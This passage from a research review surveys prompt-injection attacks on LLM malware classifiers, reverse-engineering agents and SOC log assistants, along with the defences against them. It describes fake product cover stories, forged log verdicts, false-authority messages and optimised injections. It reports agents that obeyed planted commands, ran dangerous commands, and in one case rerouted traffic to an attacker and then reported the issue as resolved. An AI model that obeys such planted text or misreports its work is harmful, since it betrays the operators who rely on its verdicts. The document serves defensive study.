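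### A cover story instead of a command

Choi and colleagues tested whether false but coherent product information would work better than commands. They started with 50 malicious Windows programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the extracted record, classified 35 of them as malicious before any attack, and they used those 35 in the main experiment.

They gave each program a small block of data that Windows never runs. The block contained a cover story that the program was part of a real security product. The story included the product's name and maker, matching version numbers and dates, and an innocent explanation for behaviour that usually looks suspicious. This explanation was plausible because real security products also watch other programs, start automatically and send data to a server.

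Direct commands to the model changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts to benign, while the cover story changed 30. The table shows the verdicts of three models on the altered files.

| Model | Benign | Unknown | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a file benign, but they often did not call it malicious either. This can still help an attacker, because analysts usually start with the files that have the most serious verdicts. Even when the verdict remained malicious, the models' stated confidence fell by 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

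The table probably exaggerates the effect on these two models. The researchers chose the 35 files because Gemini had rated them malicious, so the other models may have rated some of them only suspicious even without the cover story. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files suspicious both with and without it, and some of these may be among its 22.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each released stronger models than the three tested, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the oldest. The results show that the attack can work on a capable model, but they are a poor guide to how often it would work today.

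The verdicts depended heavily on the details of the story. In a separate test on Gemini, a vague claim that the file was an academic sample produced 14 benign verdicts out of 35, a claim that it belonged to an authorised security test produced 18, and the security-product story produced 29. The first two claims give a reason to trust the program's author but don't explain why the program behaves as it does.

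A similar story worked less well on 40 malicious Linux programs. Gemini called 16 of them benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro rated one below malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated three below malicious. Many of these programs resembled malware that takes over routers, cameras and other small devices, and looked much less like a security product. In small trials, the story backfired when its details contradicted each other, because the model then treated the file as an impostor.

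Harmless content added to malware to fool a conventional scanner works by outweighing the incriminating evidence. A cover story written for a language model changes what that evidence seems to mean. With a monotonic detector, adding content can never lower the score that a file receives. Nobody knows how to guarantee this for a language model, because the meaning of one sentence can depend on any other.

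### A more sceptical prompt

Choi and colleagues then rewrote Gemini's instructions. They warned the model that the attacker controls a file's text, section names and metadata, and told it to verify any claim in a file about that file, but they did not mention cover stories. In a new run on the same 35 files, benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 (42.9% of the files). The defence helped with 14 files and made none worse, but many dangerous errors remained.

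The experiment included only malicious programs, so it doesn't show whether the sceptical prompt would cause more false alarms. A genuine security product also contains its maker's name, descriptions of its functions and code that watches other programs. If the model discounts the name and descriptions and cannot check them, it may flag the genuine product too.

### Agents that use a decompiler

Some systems let the model choose its own tools. A *decompiler* such as Ghidra turns a compiled program back into something like its source code. An agent can use Ghidra to decompile one part of a program, read the result and decide what to look at next. It learns more this way, but it also reads more text that the program's author wrote.

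Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, made an agent describe a different program from the one it was examining. They put a long text into a small program and wrote the code so that the compiler would keep it. The text imitates the agent's record of its own work, with a fake remark that the decompiler has made an error, a fake new request to the decompiler, and then the decompiled code of another program. The agent may mistake the text for earlier steps in its analysis.

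The attacker has to find wording that works before and after the fake code. The researchers adapted AutoDAN, a search method from work on getting around models' safety rules, to solve

maximise log P(t | c, p, d, a), over the choice of p and a

Here t is the report the attacker wants, c is the rest of the agent's conversation, d is the fake decompiler output, and p and a are the passages before and after d. P is the probability that the model writes t. The search starts with many candidate passages, keeps the ones that make t most likely, combines them and replaces some words with synonyms. The search needs the model's internal probabilities, so the attacker must have a copy of the model or a similar one.

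They ran the search on Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. One test program printed "Hello, World!", but the agent reported that it printed the first ten Fibonacci numbers. Another created a file if it did not already exist, but the agent reported that the program added two numbers. The same programs also worked against a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, without a new search. GPT-OSS-120B found the text "Hello, World!" with another tool, but its conclusion did not take the text into account.

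These are toy programs, and the method has practical limits. Ghidra cuts off text after 2,048 characters, so a long fake program does not fit in one piece. A human analyst would also notice such long, strange text. The attack is therefore most useful against systems that no person checks.

### Detecting the injected text

In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) tried to detect this kind of text before the agent reads it. They built 20 attack programs and first used a simple pattern search for the angle-bracketed markers that chat software uses to show who is speaking. Replacing the angle brackets with square ones hid all 20 programs from the search.

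The change also weakened the attack, because the models no longer recognised the markers as easily. Successful attacks fell from 20 to 8 against Qwen3-8B, but only from 13 to 10 against GPT-OSS-120B. The larger model was better at interpreting the altered markers, so they were more effective against it.

The researchers also trained a neural network to classify the text that Ghidra's tools return. On a test set, it caught every malicious text, while the pattern search caught 60%. About one in six of the classifier's alarms was false. The published figures imply that the test set contained only five malicious texts and 36 harmless ones, so the results are weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on real software.

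The more informative test was an adaptive attack, in which the search also tried to fool the classifier:

maximise log(1 − D) + λ · log P(t | the agent's conversation)

D is the classifier's probability that the text is malicious, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to fooling the agent. The table compares the classifier's performance before and after this tuning. The first column counts 24 functions because four of the 20 programs contained two functions with injected text.

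| What the classifier reads | Flagged before tuning | Tuned attacks that fooled both classifier and agent |
|---|---|---|
| List of readable text | 20 of 20 programs | 20 of 20 programs |
| Decompiled code | 15 of 24 functions | 13 of 20 programs |

The classifier seemed perfect on the lists of readable text, but the tuned attack beat it every time. An attacker can also keep the text out of the list while leaving it in the decompiled code. When the researchers did this, 18 of the 20 attacks worked. A detector has to examine all of the model's input, and the results on decompiled code suggest that even this is not enough.

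### Keeping tools out of the file's control

An agent's mistakes matter more when it can act on them. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) planted text in harmless test programs to make a model propose an unsafe action. Two models each examined 20 programs and proposed the action in 35 of the 40 cases. Neither proposed it for clean versions of the same programs. When the system presented the programs' contents strictly as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, the number of unsafe proposals fell from 35 to 15.

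A fixed set of rules outside the model then checked every proposed action. The rules deny requests such as direct command-line access or a connection to an address the attacker chose. In the comparison, they blocked all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 legitimate requests. The model can still misjudge the program, but the attacker cannot use text to make it run whatever they want.

In a later test with a short sequence of real tool calls, the planted text produced no unsafe proposals. The rate of 35 in 40 may therefore depend heavily on how the text reaches the model. The experiments also used synthetic programs and did not cover agents that plan long investigations on their own.

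### Checking where a claim comes from

Choi and colleagues recommend that the ordinary tool that reads the file also check the file's claims. If a file contains a company's name, the tool can look for a valid digital signature from that company. It can then mark the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted, so the model doesn't have to guess from the wording. The researchers did not test this proposal.

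Such checks would probably help most against cover stories that use a well-known product's name. But many legitimate programs have no signature, so an unverified file is not necessarily malicious. A valid signature proves who signed a file, but not that the file is harmless.

Santos-Grueiro tested a related check for claims that several tools seem to confirm. Suppose a harmless program contains text suggesting that it steals passwords. One tool lists the text, the decompiler shows it in the code, and a summary repeats it. The model apparently has three pieces of evidence, but they all come from the same place in the file.

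In one experiment, a rule that counted such records separately accepted 23 of 40 false claims. A stricter rule, which counted all records from one place as a single piece of evidence, accepted none. Both rules accepted all 40 properly supported claims. With real output from three analysis tools, the looser rule accepted all 32 false claims and the stricter one accepted none.

The stricter rule was almost certain to reject these claims, because each was built for the test from repeated or related records. The more useful finding is that it did not also reject well-supported claims. The rule depends on the system recording where each piece of evidence came from, because nobody can reliably reconstruct this once a tool has merged the evidence into a paragraph of text.

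### Refusals and second opinions

BugsToday advises companies to escalate a file when the model refuses to analyse it, and never to count the refusal as a clean result. Companies could sensibly treat an aborted or incomplete analysis the same way, since the fake errors in the macOS backdoor are meant to cause one. This is an easy change to the software around the model, and it works even if the model keeps refusing.

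If every refusal is escalated to a person, an attacker could overwhelm the analysts by adding forbidden topics to thousands of files. ESET warns of a similar tactic, in which attackers cause delays by steering an AI agent towards actions that require human approval. A company could deal with many refusals automatically by running the file in a sandbox before involving an analyst.

For scripts, the software could also remove comments before the model reads the file. The FRUITSHELL, GuardBreaker and Hades texts are all comments, and removing them would not change what the scripts do. This would not help with a compiled program such as the macOS backdoor, where the text is stored with the program's other data.

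A conventional detector gives some protection when the language model fails because it does not interpret the cover story, although the added data can still affect it. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, Windows Defender originally detected 39 of the 50 Windows programs. After the change, it missed 10 of these, apparently because the added data disturbed the features it relies on. It still detected the other 29, while Gemini classified only 4 of its 35 as malicious.

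If the language model can add alarms but not dismiss them, malware that describes itself as harmless cannot use the model to cancel an alarm from the conventional detector. But many companies want a language model because it can dismiss false alarms, and this rule would prevent that. As a compromise, a company could let the model dismiss an alarm only when its reasons rest on facts that another tool has verified, such as a valid signature from a known company, and not on the file's description of itself.

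## Instructions hidden in security logs read by language models

An attacker who probes a website can put instructions in its logs just by sending a request, and a language model may later read those logs. A malware author who hides instructions in a file has to wait for someone to give that file to a model.

A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks, reviews such logs. Servers, firewalls and laptops send their logs to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which stores them and raises alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes first-level triage, in which an analyst searches the SIEM for evidence about an alert and decides whether to escalate it. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) cites industry reports that analysts face thousands of alerts a day. Companies therefore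 want language models to label alerts, summarise incidents and recommend responses.

### How an attacker writes to the log

A browser's request contains the requested web address, the browser's name and version, and often the address of the page the user came from. An attacker can put any text in these fields. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that failed requests are an especially reliable way to get text into a log, because engineers need to know what input caused an error. On a test social network, their tool sent 120 requests and got its text into 29 records. In one of them, the text appeared as the name of a user who did not exist.

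Attackers can also use failed logins to put instructions in logs. In a demonstration, the security company LevelBlue used the attempted username to tell the model to replace the attacking computer's name and address with those of a payroll computer, and the domain field to tell it not to mention the change. An analyst who trusts the model's summary may investigate the payroll computer while the real attack continues.

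An attacker who attempts SQL injection through a web address can end the address with a note telling the language model reviewing the log that the entry is harmless. The targeted company can't just stop logging addresses, because the address is also evidence of the attack.

### Four kinds of message and four ways to handle them

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this attack on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They generated logs of attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing, then added a message to one field of each. They used four kinds of message: a direct command to ignore the model's instructions, a false claim that a SOC administrator had already cleared the entry, forged formatting that imitated the end of the log entry and added a final verdict of "benign", and a command with a prefix that made it look like encoded text.

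The model had to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. Without defences, it received the fields as plain text. A *structured prompt* puts each field between labelled tags and includes a warning that the contents are untrusted data. *Filtering* uses the structured prompt and also replaces suspicious phrases found by a keyword search. *Constrained output* uses the structured prompt and limits the model to a fixed set of answers, such as "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious".

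Each of the 48 combinations used 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones. The table shows the share of malicious logs for which the two most effective kinds of message succeeded.

| Task and message | No defence | Structured prompt | Filtering | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
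| Summary, forged formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, forged formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct commands never changed a label, and they spoiled at most 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. The fake encoded text never worked. Pandey and Bhujang think developers have trained models to resist the well-known phrase "ignore previous instructions".

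Across all message types and tasks, the average success rate was 26.6% without defences, 17.3% with a structured prompt, 13.2% with filtering and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages make the defences look better than they are, because half of the messages rarely worked even without defences. A sensible attacker would use one of the two kinds in the table, for which the average fell from about half to about a quarter. Most of the rates are uncertain by seven to nine percentage points, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

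### Why summaries fail more often than labels

Labelling a log takes one decision, which an obvious SQL injection largely settles. Summarising it also involves choosing which facts to include and how serious to make them sound, and a forged verdict can influence all of these choices. The scoring also contributes to the difference, because a label counted as a success for the attacker only if it was "benign", whereas a summary counted if it accepted the planted instruction, omitted the attack or ended with a false all-clear.

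Pandey and Bhujang also looked for explicit benign verdicts and found none in undefended summaries of logs with forged formatting, although the attack had spoiled 96% of those summaries. A monitor that searches only for the word "benign" would therefore miss a summary that describes an attack as ordinary traffic. The count of zero may be slightly too low, because the one spoiled summary they print contains the word. Even so, a useful monitor would have to check whether the summary omits attacks, for instance by comparing it with what a conventional detector found in the same logs.

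### What a fixed set of answers can do

Constrained output limits what the model can write, but the attacker's message can still influence which answer it picks. The list of allowed answers has to include "benign" because many logs are harmless. A message claiming that an administrator has cleared the entry can lead the model to pick "benign" as easily as it could lead the model to write a reassuring sentence.

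For labels, adding the fixed answers to the structured prompt raised the success rate of false authority from 15% to 33%, a larger increase than chance would explain. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that limiting the possible answers pushes a model towards "benign" when it already gives the claim some weight, but they did not test this explanation.

Requiring a fixed answer format was a much better defence in *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026), which tested an agent that collects evidence from computers after a break-in. The attacker created a scheduled task on a compromised Windows machine. The task's settings contained closing brackets, the start of a fake new record, and an order from a supposed security administrator to report that there was no threat. When the analyst's request demanded an answer in a set format, the attack succeeded in 0% of trials on three models and 12% on a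 fourth. With three requests that were worded more loosely, it succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on Qwen3-235B, but in only 0% to 34% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The format may not fully explain the result. The strict request also listed the warning signs to look for, and its sample answer marked the computer as suspicious. The attacker asked for a sentence that did not fit the format, but an attacker who knew the format could ask for "suspicious: false" instead. Nakajima gives no false-alarm rate for clean computers, which would show whether the sample answer biased the models.

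### Stronger models and agents that can act

GPT-4o mini is a poor stand-in for a current SOC assistant. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 35 alerts without injections. GPT-4o mini judged 51.4% correctly, compared with 88.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 97.1% for GPT-5. Pandey and Bhujang's logs were also synthetic, and real systems may shorten or reformat a message before a model reads it. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* set out to catalogue which attacker-written fields survive this processing in a production SIEM.

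*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) had four stronger models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2) handle simulated incidents, with the power to isolate computers, block web domains and reset accounts. Planted text counted as influencing a model's actions if the model used a name or other detail that appeared only in that text. Obvious commands influenced the models' actions in 0% to 7% of cases, and messages written to fit the incident did so in 15% to 25%.

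These agents also took at least one wrong containment action, such as isolating the wrong computer, in 45% to 82.5% of the incidents. Every scenario contained planted text, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the agents would have made without it.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to fix faults and can run commands. Shah planted commands in the logs, intercepted whatever the agents tried to run, and counted how often an agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

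| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told only to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The other three models ran the command in 12% to 33% of trials. In five trials of each, GPT-4o never obeyed an obvious "system override" but always obeyed a command attributed to a fictitious company procedure. Llama's high rate partly reflects a general tendency to run dangerous commands, which it did in 44% of trials on logs with no attack in them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command but was still unsafe, because it ran other dangerous commands in 19% of the attack trials. It ran none in the harmless trials.

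Log formatting also hid the attacks from prompt-injection detectors. Microsoft's flagged one of the 32 planted texts and Google's flagged none, although both flagged the same texts outside a log.

Pasquini and colleagues found a similar pattern with agents that repair computer systems. The agents usually flagged ordinary prompt injections as suspicious, but they tended to accept a plausible false diagnosis. In one test, the attacker planted text blaming page errors on an outdated web server and recommending an upgrade from a source the attacker chose. An agent running GPT-4o adopted the recommendation and added the server's exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied. The added detail made the false diagnosis more convincing to anyone who reviewed it.

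In these tests, stronger models mostly resist blunt commands but remain vulnerable to text that resembles normal work. Attack success rates vary too much to give a single figure for the risk, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### Attacks on products in use

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes an attack on a real product, Google's log assistant, using text planted in the browser-name field. The assistant's summary could show the user a phishing link, while the planted text stayed hidden unless the user opened the full log entry. Google stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries, which removes one harmful result but doesn't stop the model from treating the attacker's text as an instruction.

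In August 2026, researchers from the startup Tenet demonstrated a more damaging version. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded it word for word. When an analyst asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to review the event, the agent changed settings to send the company's web traffic to the attacker's domain and reported the issue as resolved. Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks, says that this worked nine times out of ten.

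These were all demonstrations by researchers. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) says that malware containing text addressed to its analyst has been observed in attacks, but describes the suppression of SOC alerts only as a likely next step.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

The standard remedy for SQL injection is to send the database its command and the user's text separately. McHugh cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that language models have no equivalent. Designers therefore try to limit what a misled model can do.

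*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences for agents that manage networks. The attacks included fake approvals and fake emergencies. Without defences, three small models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. Safety instructions and markings around untrusted text cut this to between 18% and 26%. A second check by a language model that did not see the attacker's text cut it to 10%. A ban on all configuration changes cut it to 5% but also blocked every legitimate change.

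The most successful defence was a fixed rule outside the model that allowed a change only if the company's approval records listed it for that device and time. The rule blocked all 240 attacks and allowed all the approved changes. The experiment's design made this result almost certain, because the attacker could not edit the records and the researchers used the same records to define a safe change. The rule depends on the records being accurate, and an urgent change has to wait until someone approves it.

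Addington's Agent-Lock applies the same principle to a SOC. The model proposes an action, and fixed rules allow it, block it or refer it to a person. One rule forbids the agent to isolate or shut down the most critical machines, whatever the logs contain. In 50 synthetic cases, each run five times, the unprotected agent took a wrong or destructive action in 22% of those with planted text or false evidence. Requiring the agent to state its actions in a fixed format reduced the rate only to 18%, while the full set of rules reduced it to zero.

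The rules added 54 milliseconds of delay and blocked 6% of valid actions, and the share of real threats handled correctly fell from 98% to 94%. They also depend on an accurate list of critical machines. If an attacker takes over one of these machines, the agent can't isolate it, so a person has to respond.

Nguyen proposes a narrower check, in which every detail of an action, such as the address to block, must come from a trusted field, not from the model's free text. In a trial on a working detection system, planted text led to a harmful action in three of eight scenarios without the defence and in none with it. One of these actions cut off the network's own gateway. Eight scenarios are too few to estimate a success rate.

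### Keeping untrusted text away from verdicts

As in malware analysis, restricting a model's actions does not stop it from reaching the wrong verdict. Nakajima's restricted permissions stopped the agent from running an attacker's programs but not from overlooking evidence.

Protecting a model's verdict on a log means keeping the attacker's text away from that model. Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes user-written content from logs before the agent reads them. They report that it blocked their attacks without making the agent worse at repairs. This approach suits repairs because engineers can usually diagnose a fault without knowing what a user typed. A security operations centre often needs that text, since removing the web address from a log of an SQL injection would also remove the evidence of the attack.

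*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent normally reads records whose fields accept only set types of value, and the system stores free text separately. The agent can still open the text when it needs to, but from then on only labels and a warning protect the agent. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, recommend a similar split between fields that the cloud provider generates and fields that a visitor can write, but acknowledge that their prototype does not yet fully implement it.

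A SOC could also have a conventional detector read the web address and report to the model only which attack pattern the address matched and how the server responded. The attacker could then no longer use that field to give the model instructions. But the model also couldn't detect attacks that the detector doesn't recognise, and detecting those is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

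Pandey and Bhujang would let the model read the text but require it to cite specific fields for any benign verdict. They would allow a recommendation of no action only when a machine can check the evidence. Fields that the attacker wrote should not count as evidence, just as a malware file's description of itself should not. Many harmless alerts will have no independent evidence to clear them, so analysts would still have to review those.

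## How general defences work and how they hold up under tests built to break them

Many defences suit only one kind of system. Preventing untrusted text from triggering actions protects an agent that reads logs but does nothing for a virus scanner, and query limits stop only attackers who need many queries. In principle, a defender can use adversarial training and randomised smoothing with almost any learned model.

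### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for the model weights that make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that search:

minimise over φ: the average of [ max L(f(x′), y), over every x′ in Δ(x) ]

Here φ stands for the weights of the model f, x is a training example with the correct label y, and L is the loss. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker could make. For malware, it should contain only programs that still work. The inner part finds the altered version that the model gets most wrong, and the outer part adjusts the weights to get that version right. Training repeats these two steps many times.

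Nobody can check every program in Δ(x), so in practice the inner step uses only the programs that the defender's chosen attack finds. The model is therefore trained little on changes outside Δ(x), or on changes inside it that the attack misses.

*REPLICANT* reports how much this matters for seven Android malware detectors. The researchers hardened each detector twice, each time using a different attack that hides malware by adding code from harmless apps. APG, from earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues, always adds the piece of code that seems to help most, while REPLICANT learns by trial and error which pieces to add. The attackers had full knowledge of the detectors. F1 again combines missed attacks and false alarms into a score out of 100.

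| Attack used in training | Malware that evaded with REPLICANT | Malware that evaded with APG | F1 with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% (separate test) | not given | 80.4 |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3 |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8 |

APG repeatedly selects similar pieces of code, so detectors trained on it learn to resist only a narrow range of attacks. REPLICANT tries more varied combinations during its own training, and training detectors on it also protected them against APG. This protection lowered their F1 by 5.6 points in the first month after training.

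The protection also depended on which code pieces the attacker had. In another test, the researchers trained the detectors using only half of the available pieces. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3%. A real attacker can take code from any harmless app, so a defender can't expect to have trained on all of it.

Hardening can also wear off. Malware detectors need regular retraining because malware changes. When the researchers updated hardened detectors every month with ordinary new examples, the average evasion rate over three years rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding freshly attacked examples to each update kept it at 0.6%, and F1 was almost as high as with ordinary updates. These evasion rates are probably too low, because the attacker in this test learned nothing new during the three years.

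Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found even less carry-over between two attacks on a Windows detector that converts each program into an image and classifies the image. One attack, PGD, changes the image's pixels by repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps. The other, MalGuise, changes the program itself by rerouting some of its function calls through added code, without altering its behaviour.

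| Training | Evaded with PGD | Evaded with MalGuise | Malware caught with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| On PGD | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| On MalGuise, recent files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| On MalGuise, recent and older files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training a malware detector on PGD attacks appears to work very well only when the attack matches the one used in training. It gave no protection against MalGuise, and 75.9% of the malware evaded the detector when PGD could change each pixel four times as much as in training. The PGD results are also weak evidence about real malware, because nobody checked that a working program could produce the altered images.

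Training on MalGuise with recent files was useful and took little computation, though the attack was not very effective on this detector even before the training. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector that reads a file's bytes directly. Adding the older files made the results much worse. The detector then missed more than two-thirds of ordinary malware, and each monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of about 15 minutes.

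### A majority vote among noisy copies

Unlike adversarial training, *randomised smoothing* can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, provided that the attacker's change to the input is small enough. The defender adds random noise to each of many copies of an input, has the model classify them all, and takes the majority answer. A small change to the input hardly alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can't alter the vote by much.

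Suppose that there are two possible answers, the noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies gets the majority answer. The guaranteed radius is

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average a point must be for a share p of the bell curve to lie below it. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28. If σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and no change smaller than this can reverse the majority. The size of a change is again the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes.

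The formula comes from the worst possible model. Inputs can be treated as points in space, with a boundary between "malicious" and "harmless". If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the malicious side, the best boundary for the attacker is a flat one, 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from the input. The attacker can move the input straight towards this boundary, and the vote is tied when the input reaches it. With a boundary of any other shape, the attacker has to move the input at least as far to tie the vote.

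The defender can only estimate p by sampling. If 900 out of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the true share could be a little lower, so the defender uses a value of about 0.88, which gives a radius of about 0.6. The guarantee then holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p and the model's accuracy.

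A radius of 0.64 is small for an image. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. If each ranges from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, a total change of 0.64 shifts each value by less than half of one step on a 256-step scale. DualShield, which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes, has a similar gap between its guarantee and the attacks it faces.

### Deleting bytes instead of adding noise

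This kind of noise makes no sense for a program. A byte has to be a whole number, and its value is often a code, so 75 may be no closer in meaning to 74 than to 200. Inserting one byte at the start of a file also shifts all the others, so two almost identical files can differ at nearly every position.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes the copies by deleting bytes at random. It measures an attack by *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into the other.

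Let q be the probability of deleting each byte, and suppose an attacker replaces r bytes of a malicious file. In a share qʳ of the copies, all the replaced bytes disappear, and what remains could just as well have come from the original file. If a share p of the original's copies got the answer "malicious", at most 1 − p got the wrong answer. The altered file is therefore certain to keep the majority as long as

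qʳ − (1 − p) ≥ 1/2

With q = 0.995 and p = 0.9, the left side is 0.503 for 101 replaced bytes and just under 0.5 for 102, so the guarantee covers 101 bytes. Even a unanimous vote would cover only 138 bytes. Huang and colleagues proved that the same limit applies when the attacker also inserts and deletes bytes.

The test used MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. Deleting 99.5% of the bytes from each copy lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 98.9% to 96.5%. Although each copy keeps only 0.5% of the bytes, 1,000 copies together contain about 99% of the file. The median guarantee was 137 bytes, about 0.06% of a file. Deleting 99.9% raised it to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%. Smoothing is also slow, taking roughly nine seconds for a 1 MB file on a desktop computer with unoptimised software.

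Attackers usually change far more than 137 bytes. The table shows the median change made by five published attacks, and how often each succeeded with and without smoothing. For these tests, the researchers used a lower deletion rate of 97%, which guarantees a median of only 22 bytes.

| What the attack does | Median change | Success, no defence | Success, RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits fields in the file header | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
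| Edits unused header bytes | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Moves pieces of code (full knowledge) | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Fills unused space (full knowledge) | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Appends parts of harmless files | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

The two attacks small enough for a guarantee of this scale rarely worked on the undefended model. The other three were 100 to 15,000 times too large for the guarantee to cover, so smoothing offers no proof of protection against them. Its effect on them was also erratic. On a second collection of malware, smoothing cut the success rate of the fourth attack from 96% to 43.9% but raised that of the fifth from 76.2% to 100%. Skylight Cyber's trick of adding a game's text to malware most resembles the fifth attack.

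Huang and colleagues defend the size of their guarantee by noting that 83% of matches for a widely used set of written detection rules depend on fewer than 128 bytes. The comparison is fair for written rules, but attackers usually have to change more of a file to fool a learned model.

The defender can increase the guarantee for malware by requiring fewer "malicious" votes to flag a file. At one setting, the median guarantee rose to 582 bytes for malware and fell to 1 byte for harmless files, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.5%. This trade makes sense if attackers only want to hide malware, but some may also want to get a rival's software blocked. The guarantee of a monotonic classifier, such as that of Herzog and colleagues, has no size limit but covers only additions.

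### Why published defences fail

Most defences have no proof, so the only evidence for them is that attacks have failed. That evidence is weak if the attacks were designed for an undefended model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one that the tester builds after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If the defender then changes the defence, the tester has to start again.

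In 2018, researchers broke six of the nine defences accepted for a leading machine-learning conference before it took place. Defenders responded by testing more carefully, and the share using adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got around all of them. All but one of the teams behind those defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

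The attacks that broke these defences needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an adaptive attack that had already broken a different defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a poor measure of success for the attack to maximise. If a high value of that measure does not mean that the model is wrong, even a perfect search for inputs that increase it can fail.

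Some defences only make the gradient useless to an attacker. One of the 13 changed a neural network so that each layer kept its largest values and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input could then switch many values on or off, so an attacker could no longer use the gradient to work out how to change the input. The adversarial examples still existed, and an attacker can search for them without the gradient, for example by testing many nearby inputs.

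Cleaning the input before classification, as the defences for quantum key distribution do, has a similar weakness. The gradient through the cleaning step may be hard to calculate, but attackers have had a standard way around this since 2018. They run the real cleaning step to compute the model's output, then calculate the gradient as if the step left the input unchanged. This approximation is often accurate enough, because a good cleaning step changes the input only a little.

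Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences made adversarial training less effective when combined with it. The defence weakened the attack used in training, so the model trained on easy examples.

The same problem has reappeared with language models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection on five models, using an attacker that could see only outputs and adapted to each defence. Fixed sets of attacks often made the defences look stronger than they were. Many were either insecure or stopped the agent from doing much of its legitimate work. Agents were particularly vulnerable when the user's request was vague, probably because planted text can then pass for part of the task.

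Adaptive attacks do not always succeed. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested prompt injections written by hand to suit each situation. They succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5 mini, 5.6% against GPT-5.1 and 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, only slightly more often than standard injections. The researchers think the attacks were weak, and that finding strong ones for leading models is an unsolved problem. The low rates may also reflect real progress in the models, and this kind of test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

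### AI systems that break defences

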